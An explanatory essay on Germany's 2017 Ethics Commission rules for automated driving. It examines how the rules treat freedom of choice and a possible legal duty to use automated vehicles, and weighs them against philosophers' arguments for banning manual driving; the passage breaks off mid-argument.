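# Freedom of choice and compulsory automation in Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving

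## The commission and its report

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving was a panel of fourteen experts that advised the German government from September 2016 to June 2017. It considered cars in which a technical system does some or all of the driving ("automated") and which exchange data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or central servers ("connected"). Alexander Dobrindt, the federal minister of transport and digital infrastructure, appointed the panel. Udo Di Fabio, a professor of constitutional law at Bonn and a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The two men presented the final report in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), an announcement by acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences.

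The report contains twenty short rules. Some deal with crash dilemmas, in which a car that cannot stop must hit one person or another. Others address whether people who prefer to drive themselves should still be allowed to once machines drive more safely than humans, a question that could affect far more people.

### Members and working method

The ministry, then abbreviated BMVI, asked the commission to develop "the necessary ethical guidelines" for automated and connected driving. The English edition of the report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), lists the members and their posts. Dirk Heckmann, Eric Hilgendorf and the former federal public prosecutor Kay Nehm were lawyers, like Di Fabio. Matthias Lutz-Bachmann and Christoph Lütge came from philosophy and business ethics, and Anton Losinger was an auxiliary bishop of Augsburg. Manfred Broy, Henning Kagermann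 and Armin Grunwald brought expertise in software, engineering and technology assessment. The two members from carmakers were Renata Jungo Brüngger, Daimler's board member for integrity and legal affairs, and Ulrich Eichhorn, Volkswagen's head of research and development. August Markl was president of the motoring club ADAC, and Klaus Müller led the federation of German consumer organisations.

The commission included representatives of carmakers and drivers, but no member came from an organisation of pedestrians, cyclists or crash victims, who bear much of the danger that other people's driving creates. This absence does not show that the result was biased, but it is relevant to the argument about third-party risk.

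The commission worked independently but met at the ministry for its five full sessions. Its members also took test drives in experimental vehicles from several manufacturers. Five groups did the detailed work. Hilgendorf's group covered unavoidable harm, Heckmann's covered data, and Grunwald's covered the interaction between human and machine. Lutz-Bachmann's group covered the ethical context beyond road traffic, and Kagermann's covered responsibility for software and infrastructure. Judging by the groups' titles, none was devoted specifically to compulsory automation.

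In January 2017 the commission also heard nine outside experts. A ministry official explained the government's aims, and other officials covered data protection and IT security. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin spoke about dilemmas, and Joachim Damasky of the car industry's association spoke about the human-machine interface. Peter Dabrock, chairman of the national ethics council, discussed ethical questions that other new technologies had raised.

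### Twenty rules and a longer discussion

Part III of the report contains the twenty rules and is only four pages long. Rules 1 to 6 state the purpose of automation and the conditions for allowing it. Rules 7 to 9 deal with unavoidable crashes, and the remaining eleven cover liability, connectivity, data, the handover between driver and machine, self-learning software and driver training.

Rule 9 strictly prohibits any choice among potential victims by age, gender or physical condition. The commission used milder language for a legal duty to use automated vehicles (rule 6) and for central control of all traffic (rule 13). It called both "ethically questionable" and attached a condition to each judgment.

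Part IV is several times longer. In it the commission explains its reasoning and admits where its members disagreed. They could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the only open question is how many of them to save, so they recommended further study. The commission answered some other questions only in general terms. On how far drivers should be free to take back control from a safer machine, for example, it left the weighing of safety against freedom to a democratic process bound by fundamental rights. Because part IV mixes conclusions with open problems, readers cannot treat all of it as the commission's settled position, as they can the rules.

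The commission's report had no legal force. The Bundesregierung (2017), Germany's federal government, welcomed the results in August 2017 and announced separate work on binding requirements for how cars are programmed to handle unavoidable crashes. The law firm Hunton quotes Di Fabio as speaking of "initial guidelines". Parliament had legislated on its own timetable. Bundesregierung's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, an undated question-and-answer page, gives the date of the country's first Act on Automated Driving as 21 June 2017, one day after the commission presented its report. The Act permitted cars that drive themselves under certain circumstances with a driver on board. A second Act in 2021 allowed cars without a driver in approved areas of the road network.

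Engineers disagreed about how useful the rules would be. In Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor*, a collection of expert reactions from June 2017, Karsten Lemmer of the German Aerospace Center said the report offered no final answers but was a very good framework for legal and social debate. Hermann Winner, who held the chair of automotive engineering at Darmstadt, said he could derive hardly any concrete programming guidance from it. Winner's criticism is partly justified for the rules on crashes, which programmers would have to turn into code. It matters less for compulsory automation, because the guidance there is meant for a legislature.

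### Levels of automation and a problem of translation

A duty to use automated vehicles would demand different things depending on how much of the driving the vehicle does. The commission used a scale from the German car industry's association. At Level 2 the driver has full control and the system assists. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but has to take over when the system asks. At Level 4 the driver can hand over the whole task under defined conditions of road type, speed range and environment, such as weather. Level 5 has no such limits. *Die Stufen der Fahrzeugautomatisierung*, a chart by the think tank Agora Verkehrswende based on the same scale, describes Level 4 as needing no driver in the specific use case and Level 5 as needing none from start to destination. The commission concentrated on these two levels.

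The commission's translators sometimes rendered the German names for the levels of automation literally and sometimes converted them to the international labels. The German original, BMVI's *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), calls Level 3 *hochautomatisiert* ("highly automated"), Level 4 *vollautomatisiert* ("fully automated") and Level 5 *fahrerlos* ("driverless"). International usage follows the engineering association SAE, which calls Level 4 "high automation" and Level 5 "full automation". The Federal Ministry of Transport now uses the SAE labels on its English website, and the American road safety agency NHTSA uses them too.

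| Level | German term in the report | SAE label | Terms in the English edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *hochautomatisiert* | conditional automation | "conditionally automated" in most of the discussion; "highly automated" in rule 17 |
| 4 | *vollautomatisiert* | high automation | "fully automated" in rules 1 and 6; "highly automated" in much of the discussion |
| 5 | *fahrerlos* | full automation | "driverless" or "self-driving"; once "fully automated", in the passage on liability |

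The slip even occurs within a single passage, the commission's discussion of compulsion. Its heading is a question about a legal requirement to use "fully automated" systems, while its last sentence is about the safety of "highly automated" ones. The German text uses the same word in both places.

A reader who knows the international labels will take "fully automated" in rule 6 to mean Level 5, and will conclude that the commission objected only to a law that ends human driving everywhere. The German wording points to Level 4, and a duty to use Level 4 vehicles could be much narrower. A commuter might have to switch the system on for the motorway but remain free to drive through the village. The commission's doubts extend to this narrower duty, and presumably apply with more reason to the wider one. The German terms are not entirely consistent, however. In the same closing sentence on compulsion,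 the commission used "autonomous", a word it had earlier attached to Level 5, and *vollautomatisiert* as if they were interchangeable.

German usage of "fully automated" is still not settled. *Autonomes Fahren*, a May 2026 paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), called Level 5 *Vollautomatisierung* in a table, then used the adjective for Level 4 a few pages later. It also noted that "highly or fully automated" in the road traffic act covers only Level 3, and that a government bill of January 2026 would replace the phrase with "automated". Any duty to use automated driving is still far off. The paper reported that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had reached German roads in significant numbers, and that Mercedes-Benz and BMW had announced early in 2026 that they would drop their Level 3 systems because of high costs and weak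 demand.

### The positive balance of risks

The commission addressed when the state may allow automated cars on the road before it addressed whether anyone must use one. Under rule 2, authorities may license a system only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". Rule 3 adds that if the balance is positive, residual risks that no available technology can remove do not justify keeping the system off the road.

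The test is whether automated driving reduces harm overall. When the commission first met, Grunwald put road deaths in Germany at about 3,500 a year in *Automatisiertes Fahren*, the Science Media Center's collection of expert statements. He argued that these ordinary deaths were a more serious ethical problem than rare dilemmas. If automated cars covering the same distance killed, hypothetically, 1,000 people, the balance would be positive even if some of those 1,000 would have survived with a human driver. In the same collection, Christoph Stiller, an engineer at Karlsruhe, compared automated driving to the airbag, which saves many lives and occasionally causes a tragic accident.

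The commission did not specify how large the improvement required by Rule 2 must be, or which human drivers set the standard. In its discussion of liability, it wrote that automated functions must be "statistically safer than human drivers", and asked how much safer they would have to be for society to accept them and which methods could establish this reliably. An industry safety paper from BMW Group uses average human driving performance as the standard. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a system could beat it and still drive worse than a careful motorist. This may not matter much for licensing, since careful motorists can leave the system switched off, but a duty to use it might require them to accept a higher risk than before.

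Automated driving could also change who gets hurt, even if it lowers the total. Winner had raised this possibility at the start of the commission's work, and doubted that anyone could estimate the effect before automated cars were in use. The commission came closest to addressing it when discussing crash programming. It thought that minimising the number of victims could be justified if this lowered the risk to every road user equally, but it did not include that condition in the licensing test.

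Rules 2 and 3 make automated driving permissible. In the first half of rule 6, the commission went further, stating that introducing more highly automated systems "may be socially and ethically mandated" if this can unlock existing potential for limiting harm. It was thinking especially of systems that prevent collisions automatically. The reasoning is that if a technology would prevent many deaths, a society that keeps it off the road is responsible for the deaths it could have avoided. The wording is conditional, though, and applies only to introducing the systems. That is a task for legislators, licensing authorities and manufacturers, who could do it without obliging any motorist to buy a system or switch one on.

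A society may have a duty to introduce automated driving, but it is less clear whether it may also require its members to use it. An unused system prevents no collisions, so any safety argument for making it available seems also to support making people use it. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Lütge recalled that engineers had told the commission driving becomes less safe when humans intervene. Stiller had wanted the commission to consider how safe the technology should be before the state allows automated functions "or even" prescribes them. In part IV, the commission asked whether drivers have an ethical obligation not to drive themselves if this makes the roads safer.

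## The commission's case against a duty to use automated vehicles

The commission left that question open. It said more about whether the state may force people to hand over the driving. Its answer is in rules 1, 4 and 6 and three passages of part IV, and the arguments there differ in strength.

### Freedom of choice in rules 1 and 4

In rule 1 the commission said that the primary purpose of automated transport is to make the roads safer for everyone, with greater mobility second. It added that technological development "obeys the principle of personal autonomy". BMVI's German text uses the word *Privatautonomie*, a private-law term for people's freedom to arrange their own affairs, above all by deciding which contracts to make. English readers may take the translation to mean moral independence. The commission explained the principle as freedom of action for which people are themselves responsible.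 Someone with this freedom can buy an automated car, hire one, or do neither. The commission returned to the idea when discussing compulsion, asking whether new forms of mobility should have to prove themselves in market competition while the state supplies only the necessary regulation and legal certainty.

In Rule 4, the commission described a society centred on individuals, who have a claim to develop freely but also need protection. Its general principle was therefore that legislation on technology should balance "maximum personal freedom of choice" against the freedom and safety of others. Nobody can maximise one thing while balancing it against another, so the most natural reading is that the law should leave people as much choice as it can and restrict it where the freedom or safety of others requires this.

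Rule 4 refers to the safety of other people. It therefore gives the state a much better reason to interfere with drivers who endanger a cyclist than with those who endanger only themselves, although its mention of a need for protection leaves some room for interference in the second case. Since cars rarely endanger only the driver, rule 4 is not enough by itself to reject a duty to use automated vehicles.

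The commission must have regarded freedom of choice as something other than a useful feature of a transport system. Rule 2 gives the protection of people precedence over all other "utilitarian considerations". The German word, *Nützlichkeitserwägungen*, means considerations of usefulness, such as convenience or saved time. If freedom of choice were merely useful in this sense, safety would always take precedence, which could support a duty to use automated vehicles. The balancing in rule 4 would then be pointless.

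### The condition in rule 6

Rule 6 states that introducing automated systems may be ethically required, but the commission objected to a statutory duty to use fully automated systems. It also objected to the *Herbeiführung* (bringing about) of *praktische Unentrinnbarkeit* ("practical inescapability"), in which people may legally refuse a system but cannot realistically do so. The word *Herbeiführung* indicates that the commission was concerned with what governments or companies do to cause this situation.

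The commission called both *ethisch bedenklich*, which the translators translated as "ethically questionable". *Bedenken* are misgivings or reservations. German lawyers use the word for constitutional objections to a statute, which may or may not invalidate it. A legislature that wanted to introduce a duty would have to answer a serious objection, but the commission did not say this was impossible.

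Even this reservation applies only "if it entails submission to technological imperatives". The German is a little looser than "entails", requiring only that the submission be connected (*verbunden*) with the duty, whether or not it follows necessarily. The rule does not define technological imperatives, although the reservation's scope depends heavily on what they are.

If Parliament required every car on the motorway to drive itself, the occupants would, on a broad reading, be submitting to technological imperatives simply because the system sets the speed and the distance to the car in front. But every duty to use automated driving would then meet the condition, and the commission would have had no reason to include that condition. On a narrower reading, people submit to technological imperatives when a system directs them and they cannot override it, leave it or choose their own route.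 Part IV gives this reading some support, because the commission asked there whether automation and connection threaten a "social paternalization boost", in the words of BMVI's English edition, if drivers can no longer bypass the system by their own decisions and traffic flows are under comprehensive control. On this reading, a motorway duty that left drivers an emergency override and a free choice of route might escape the objection in rule 6, while a duty to join a centrally steered network would not.

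The commission closed the rule with a phrase in brackets, a "prohibition on degrading the subject to a mere network element". "Subject" means a person who thinks and decides, not an object that others move about. In a connected system, each car is a network element that sends and receives data and adjusts its movements to the rest. The worry is that the person inside would count for no more than the car. "Prohibition" (*Verbot*) is a much stronger word than *bedenklich*. The two are compatible if the commission thought that degrading people in this way is always wrong but was unsure whether a duty to use automated cars would do it.

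### Declining a technology and choosing badly

In part IV the commission also argued from autonomy, without the condition in rule 6. It said that people who take responsibility for their actions are free to use what technology offers or to leave some of it unused. In its view, compulsory automation would severely restrict their opportunities for development, including the enjoyment of driving. This argument applies to any duty, even one with an override.

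The freedom to decline would mean little if people needed a good reason. In its passage on overruling the machine, the commission held that autonomous people may also take decisions that are "objectively unreasonable". Its examples were a more aggressive driving style and exceeding the advisory speed limit. The advisory limit (*Richtgeschwindigkeit*) is 130 km/h on motorways without a fixed limit, and drivers may lawfully exceed it. Aggressive driving is a poor example, because it endangers other people and the state already punishes the worse forms of it.

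In considering how the state might prevent such choices, the commission invoked the *mündiger Bürger*, the citizen capable of judging for himself. The state would contradict this ideal if it imposed inescapable rules on large areas of life, supposedly for the citizen's own good, and used social engineering to stop deviant behaviour before it began. Under an ordinary traffic law, a driver can break the speed limit to get an injured passenger to hospital and answer for it afterwards. A car that cannot exceed the limit rules out the offence but also takes away the decision, which is a loss even if most of the decisions it prevents would have been bad.

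Still, the commission's wording narrows its argument considerably. A duty that applies only on motorways does not regulate large areas of life, and a legislature that wants to protect pedestrians is not acting for the driver's own supposed good. The commission also concluded only that there is no ethical rule "that always places safety before freedom", so a parliament could weigh the two and choose safety in a particular case without contradicting the commission.

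### Decisions that programmers make in advance

The commission made another argument from autonomy in its discussion of crashes. It imagined a car on a hillside road with several children playing ahead. A human driver could steer over the edge and die, or drive on and risk killing the children. In a fully automated car, the programmer or a self-learning machine would decide instead. Even if the programmer chose what most people consider right, the choice would still be a *Fremdentscheidung*, a decision by someone else, made in general terms without seeing the situation. The commission started from Kant's idea that moral self-determination is the basis of a rational existence. It concluded that people in life-and-death situations would lose that self-determination and become *fremdbestimmt* ("heteronomous" in the English edition), with others deciding for them. It also saw a danger of strong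 paternalism if the state prescribed the programming.

A legal duty to use automated cars would make the problem worse, although the passage is not about compulsion. The duty would force people to rely on a car's programmers without the agreement that people at least give when they choose such a car.

It is doubtful that this adds much to the case against a duty. Such dilemmas are rare, and a driver with half a second to react hardly exercises moral self-determination. The commission itself called the human decision intuitive, with the drawbacks of intuition. The children have no say whether a person or the system is driving. The commission's rules also restrict what programmers may decide. Lütge discussed almost the same example in TUM's interview *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*. He said that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver and that the only option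 is to brake as effectively as possible.

### Why a general gain in safety is not enough

The commission's most direct statement on compulsion is that a general improvement in safety cannot justify it on its own (*nicht alleine*). A footnote refers to an earlier passage, where the commission conceded that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, the gains in mobility, safety and time outweigh the risks at first sight. It then asked how far people may surrender themselves to their own technical creations. The commission therefore did not dispute that automation could do more good than harm, but it denied that this was enough to justify forcing people to take part.

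The commission did not say what would be enough to justify a duty. A legislature might confine the duty to places where human driving endangers others most, such as streets near schools, or to people with convictions for dangerous driving. It might reserve some roads for people who enjoy driving, so that they lose less. It might also point to benefits other than safety, such as benefits to people who cannot drive, if those benefits depended on taking human drivers off the road. The commission's sentence does not exclude any of these options.

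Under Rule 4, the best additional ground for a duty seems to be the safety of other people. But a "general" improvement in safety already includes their safety. Read strictly, the sentence means that even saving the lives of pedestrians and cyclists does not justify a duty without some further reason. The commission offered little support for this strong claim beyond the severity of the restriction, and the enjoyment of driving counts for little against deaths. A more cautious reading is that an improvement in average safety justifies a duty only if a legislature has also shown that compulsion is needed to achieve it.

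### The network element and the hijacked aircraft

If a duty really degraded people to network elements, no gain in safety could justify it under German constitutional law, which treats human dignity as inviolable. The commission modelled this reasoning on a court decision about hijacked aircraft. It cited the decision when discussing crash victims, not in rule 6, but the language is similar: the state may not sacrifice innocent people for others, because this would degrade them to a "mere instrument".

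The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) concerned the Aviation Security Act, which followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man circled over Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked aircraft. The Act allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down a plane as a last resort if someone intended to use it to kill people. The court declared this provision void because the federal legislature had no power to enact it and because shooting down a plane with innocent people on board would violate their right to life and their dignity.

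The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that the state may not turn a person into a "mere object". The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane cannot control what happens to them. By shooting them down, the state would kill them as a means to save others and deny that they have value in themselves. The court also rejected the suggestion that the people on board had become part of the weapon, since this treats human beings as parts of a thing. The commission had a similar worry about people as parts of a network. The German text of the judgment also describes the victims' situation as *Unentrinnbarkeit*, the same noun used in rule 6. Di Fabio was not among the eight judges who decided the case, and the shared word may be a coincidence.

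Being made to ride in a safer car is nevertheless a very different wrong, if it is a wrong at all. The passengers in the plane would die for the benefit of others, whereas people in a compulsory automated car would usually be safer themselves and would still decide where to go. The state also does not use people as a means when it stops them from driving, because it is limiting a danger they create. In the same judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court held that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board would not violate their dignity, since the state treats people as subjects when it holds them responsible for what they have freely set in motion. A careful motorist is not an attacker and has done nothing unlawful, so the comparison is limited. But it suggests that restricting people because of the risks of their own conduct does not in itself mean treating them as objects.

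A harder case is someone who dies because the automated car the state made them use fails in a situation that a human driver would have survived. When an interviewer asked Lütge how the commission could accept programming that reduces the number of casualties, given the 2006 judgment, he replied that the plane contains real people whom the state can identify, while a programmer does not know who the victims will be. A legislature that makes automated cars compulsory does not know this either. But a duty might not reduce the most careful drivers' risk as much as other people's, and the commission requires everyone's risk to fall equally.

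The 2006 judgment would apply much more directly to a network that steered an occupied car into a wall to keep several other cars out of a crash. If the law had required the occupants to travel in the car and they could not override it, their position would resemble that of the hijacked passengers. A ban on treating people as mere network elements makes good sense here. The commission also ruled out this case on a separate ground, that no one can have a duty to sacrifice themselves for others.

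For an ordinary duty, then, the objection has to rest on freedom, which Parliament may limit. The commission observed that a constitutional state uses absolute prohibitions only in borderline cases, such as the ban on torture, and otherwise weighs one interest against another. In the part of the judgment on attackers, the court applied the usual test, under which a restriction must be suitable for its purpose, necessary, meaning that no milder means would be equally effective, and proportionate overall. A duty to use automated cars could fail the necessity requirement if, for example, automatic emergency braking in human-driven cars saved as many lives. The court also held that the state has a duty to protect life but wide discretion over how. Pedestrians could appeal to that duty in arguing for safer traffic, though they probably could not demand that Parliament ban human driving.

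### Two stronger versions of the objection

The federal government took a stronger position in its action plan of August 2017, two months after the commission had finished: "Niemand darf zur Nutzung automatisierter Fahrsysteme gezwungen werden" (nobody may be forced to use automated driving systems). The government dropped the condition about technological imperatives, replaced "questionable" with a prohibition, and wrote "automated" where the commission had written "fully automated". It did not mention practical inescapability, and it is unclear whether a person with no realistic alternative would count as forced.

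The sentence appears under public acceptance and social dialogue, beside promises to inform people about the technology, rather than under the item on adapting road traffic law. This suggests that the government meant it more as reassurance than as a plan for legislation, and an action plan does not bind a later parliament. In summarizing the commission's findings, the government reported that responsible people are free to use technical possibilities but omitted the commission's next point, that they are free to leave some of them unused. It thus adopted an unconditional conclusion without the argument that supports it.

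Lütge's version concerns the design of the car. When TUM's interviewer asked about people who do not want to hand over responsibility, Lütge acknowledged what the engineers had said about human intervention. He then asserted a "basic right not to be obliged to submit to technology" and concluded that it must be possible to deactivate automated control. He was evidently willing to accept some loss of safety for the sake of freedom, but he did not say how much. Germany's constitution does not explicitly include this right. The nearest is the general freedom of action, which has limits.

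It is also questionable whether the right requires an off switch. A customer who freely hires a car without one is not being forced to do anything, and a law could compel people to use cars with a switch that they may press only in an emergency. The commission did not demand a switch in every vehicle. Rule 16 requires it to be clear whether a vehicle is a driverless system or has a driver who can overrule it, so the commission expected that nobody on board some vehicles would be able to overrule the system.

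Lütge's claim is hard to apply to a taxi with no driver. The passenger may be blind or have no licence, and the commission counted mobility for people who cannot drive among the benefits of automation. Letting such a passenger take control would be dangerous, and the taxi may not have a steering wheel. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) explain in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that, under the 2021 Act, a person providing "technical oversight" can remotely deactivate a Level 4 vehicle and approve certain manoeuvres. Manufacturers of Level 3 cars, by contrast, must let the driver override the system. Remote oversight keeps a human in control of the vehicle, but it does little for passengers who object to submitting to technology, since they depend on a stranger as well as on the software.

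Passengers could at least have a way to end the ride. Kriebitz and colleagues explain that the Act requires vehicles to be able to stop themselves in the safest possible place and switch on their hazard lights. A button in the cabin could start the same manoeuvre, which would let passengers get out but not take over the driving. Passengers can decline the technology when they decide whether to get in, but only if they have another way to travel.

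## The case for requiring automation, and the replies

Several philosophers have argued for a ban on human driving once automated cars are safer. They are mainly concerned with the danger drivers pose to other people, which most of the commission's remarks on paternalism do not address.

### Human drivers as drunk robots

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University in Australia, published *When human beings are like drunk robots* in 2017. They had noticed that engineers always began talks on driverless cars with the number of road deaths, and they took this reasoning to its conclusion. They argued that selling driverless cars is unethical as long as the cars are no safer than human drivers. Once the cars are safer for third parties, in their view, driving should be illegal, because anyone who takes the wheel will be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". They later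 attached the paper to Monash University's *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (2018), a submission in which they argued that Australia's National Transport Commission could not separate ethics from safety.

Sparrow and Howard held that people arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not consented. They did not deny the weaker right altogether, since every driver relies on it and lawmakers tolerate deaths that a lower speed limit would prevent. But they took public support for laws against drink-driving and passive smoking as evidence that people resent risks that transport does not require. An article in The Conversation also compares driving to smoking, which many people enjoy but the law bans in public places to protect others.

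Sparrow and Howard expected lawsuits to create pressure for a ban on manual driving. Someone injured by a driver who had chosen not to use a safer automated system could sue the driver for negligence, or the manufacturer for offering manual control. Because owners keep their cars for about ten years, a complete ban would be politically impossible at first. The more likely laws would require new cars to drive themselves and have no manual option, or forbid manual driving on public roads in cars that can drive themselves. Both laws would need only Level 4 vehicles that can handle cities and sealed country roads, so they are the kind of duty that rule 6 calls ethically questionable.

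Speed limiters would also save many lives, yet the public has not demanded them. Sparrow and Howard replied that a limiter takes something away from drivers, whereas automation frees them from a burden, so the public will have less sympathy for people who refuse automation. They may be too confident in this prediction. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *How Self-Driving Cars Threaten Autonomy*, an undated piece from an advocacy group, already warns that others could use claims about congestion to take away people's ability to drive.

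Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also concluded that the state should ban manual driving from regular traffic if automated cars become significantly safer. They argued that the risks of traffic are considerable and that people accept them only in return for some compensation, not because the risks are too small to matter. This suggests why automation could make people less willing to accept those risks. Today most people who face danger from drivers also drive, or depend on others who do. Someone who travels only in automated cars would still face danger from human drivers but would no longer need the freedom to drive in return.

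Müller and Gogoll also proposed a way to reconcile a ban with many people's fondness for driving. Other supporters of restrictions would let enthusiasts drive where there is no public traffic. *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* argues for a similar compromise, in which the good consequences of a right to drive give it some support, but the right is limited to non-public roads because manual driving harms others.

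### The argument from drunk driving

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, thought that Sparrow and Howard had asserted the comparison with drunkenness without arguing for it. Their own argument assumes Level 5 vehicles and applies only if four conditions hold:

1. Automated vehicles are as easy for consumers to obtain as ordinary ones.
2. They cost about the same.
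3. They serve people's usual purposes in travelling by car about as well and as reliably.
4. Using them puts other people at less risk of death and injury than driving does.

The argument then has three premises and two conclusions:

1. If two ways of achieving an end are equally available and similar in cost and effectiveness, but one puts others at significantly higher risk of death or injury, people must not use the riskier one.
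2. Driving puts others at significantly higher risk than travelling in an automated vehicle.
3. Automated vehicles serve the ends of car travel at least as well as driving does.
4. So, where automated vehicles are equally available, driving is a riskier way to achieve the same ends.
5. So, once automated vehicles are readily available at a comparable cost, people must not drive to achieve those ends.

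Bhargava and Berkey defended the first premise by arguing that drunk driving is wrong because it puts others at significantly higher risk than driving sober, and avoiding it is only a small burden. Drinkers must avoid it even if they have to find a sober driver or wait a few hours. If people have to accept modest burdens to spare others a significant risk, they certainly have to spare others that risk when doing so is no burden at all. They did not define "significantly", but thought that even a 5 or 10 per cent greater risk would count if it affected large populations.

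The cost of switching to an automated car varies from person to person. Someone who rents a car for a holiday and can get an automated one for the same price must take it. Someone who already owns an ordinary car may keep driving it as long as switching would cost more than a modest amount. Bhargava and Berkey therefore did not want the state to prohibit driving as soon as the four conditions hold, since many people could not afford to replace their cars and would have no other way to get to work. Instead, they defended a ban on making and selling new ordinary cars for public roads. They also argued that manufacturers should not offer a manual mode that people could use merely for pleasure. Lütge drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that freedom requires that people be able to switch the automation off.

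### Freedom and third-party risk

Sparrow and Howard could accept the commission's objection to paternalism, since their argument leaves people free to endanger themselves. Bhargava and Berkey would likewise let anyone race on a private track. Under the commission's own Rule 4, the safety of others is a reason to limit freedom. The commission therefore cannot dismiss an argument based on risk to others as paternalism, and has to show that a duty to use automation would burden drivers too much.

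Bhargava and Berkey thought that drivers would lose little. They admitted that an automated car cannot provide the pleasure of driving, but replied that nobody excuses drunk driving because drinking is pleasant. The commission also counted enjoyment among the losses, but it was concerned about people's freedom to decide for themselves as well. The third premise is false for people who want a car partly to make their own decisions on the road, because no automated car lets them do that. Passengers would still choose where and when to travel, which may be all the freedom that most commuters want. Losing the freedom to make decisions on the road is more serious in an emergency that the programmers did not foresee.

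The first premise might also seem to forbid much of today's driving, because buses and trains already endanger others less than cars do. Bhargava and Berkey answered that public transport is often less effective and more than modestly burdensome, because of fixed timetables, lack of privacy, longer journeys, crowding and difficulty finding a comfortable seat. But if a comfortable seat counts when people choose between a car and a bus, control over the vehicle should count for something when they choose between two cars. Control may still matter less than the danger to others, but Bhargava and Berkey would have to show this by weighing the two, as the commission wanted a legislature to do.

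### Compulsory vaccination

Bhargava and Berkey also compared a ban on new ordinary cars with compulsory vaccination. People who refuse a vaccine endanger others, and vaccination works fully only if nearly everyone takes part. Automated cars also become more useful as their number grows, because they can coordinate with each other. Bhargava and Berkey cited estimates that automated cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if they made up 10 per cent of vehicles, 9,600 at 50 per cent and 21,700 at 90 per cent. On these figures, each additional ten percentage points saves on average about 2,100 lives a year between 10 and 50 per cent, and about 3,000 between 50 and 90 per cent. The last people to switch would therefore make a larger difference than the first, and voluntary adoption is least likely to reach them.

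They argued that compulsory automation is in one respect easier to justify than compulsory vaccination, because it doesn't require anyone to accept an injection. They added that a vaccine brings new risks, whereas an automated car only reduces existing road risks. The second claim is doubtful. The Ethics Commission pointed out that nobody can completely rule out malfunctions in connected systems or attacks from outside. Automation could therefore add a new kind of risk, such as an attacker disabling thousands of cars at once.

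The commission itself compared crash programming to compulsory vaccination. A vaccination law lowers the general risk, although the vaccine will harm a few people and nobody knows beforehand who they will be. The commission nevertheless considered vaccination to be in everyone's interest. It used the comparison to defend programming that minimises the number of victims while lowering everyone's risk equally.

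This approval of compulsory vaccination seems to conflict with the commission's doubts about compulsory automation. One could reconcile the two by arguing that a vaccine leaves people to make their own decisions, whereas an automated car takes over decisions on every journey. This fits the concern about technological imperatives in rule 6. But an injection intrudes on the body, which many people would consider worse than having to let a car drive.

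Another way to reconcile the commission's two views is to add a condition. The commission held that a general gain in safety does not justify a duty on its own, and the vaccination passage suggests that the gain might also have to reach every individual. A duty that made everyone safer might then be justified, but not one that made the average person safer and careful drivers less safe. The commission did not draw this conclusion, which brings its position closer to Sparrow and Howard's than rule 6 alone suggests.

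Sparrow and Howard had also considered the careful driver. Because young and reckless drivers cause a disproportionate share of deaths, a machine could be safer than the average driver but less safe than most drivers. A utilitarian would introduce it anyway, but a Kantian, who objects to trading one person's safety for another's, might wait until it is safer than most drivers or even than the best one. Sparrow and Howard expected engineers to close this gap quickly. If that did not happen, they thought governments should follow the utilitarian view. The commission's condition on crash programming is closer to the Kantian view.

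### Helmets and seat belts

German courts have already accepted laws that make road users protect themselves. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the duty to wear a motorcycle helmet in an order of 26 January 1982, and later upheld the duty to wear a seat belt. These duties mainly protect the person who has to obey them, so they might seem to be the kind of paternalism that the commission opposed.

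But the courts have also pointed to the interests of others. In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court rejected the claim of a Sikh motorcyclist who wanted an exemption because a helmet would not fit over his turban. According to DW's *Sikhs have to wear helmets on motorbikes* (2019), the presiding judge said that the motorcyclist had to accept this limit on his religious freedom because it also upheld the rights of others. The legal publisher IWW explains that the helmet rule helps protect the physical and mental integrity of rescuers and the other people involved in an accident.

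This precedent favours a duty to use automated cars in one respect. A rider without a helmet endangers others only indirectly, for instance by exposing rescuers to a more distressing accident, yet this helped justify a limit on religious freedom. A driver who hits a pedestrian harms others much more directly.

But people can still ride and drive under helmet and seat belt rules. Compulsory automation would stop them from driving, which is a more severe restriction and needs a stronger justification. The 2019 decision also shows that a person's alternatives matter. As IWW notes, a rider may be entitled to an exemption only if special reasons make it unreasonable to expect him to give up motorcycling. The court saw no such reasons, partly because the man was also licensed to drive a car. German case law also allows exceptions for people who cannot wear a helmet for health reasons. A duty to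 use automated cars would probably need similar exceptions, such as for people in places where the cars do not operate.

### The harm principle and the pleasure drive

William Ratoff defended the freedom to drive in *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2022). He relied on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to restrict people only to prevent harm to others. Ratoff counted an act as harm only if it violates another person's rights. He argued that driving oneself violates nobody's rights and that the state therefore may not make automated cars compulsory.

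Ratoff accepted that people have some right not to be exposed to unnecessary risks, and that driving would create such a risk once a safer car offered the same benefits. But he argued that joggers also create an unnecessary risk, since they could use a treadmill at home, and nobody thinks they violate the rights of people they might knock over on the pavement. He concluded that people have a right only against *significant* unnecessary risks.

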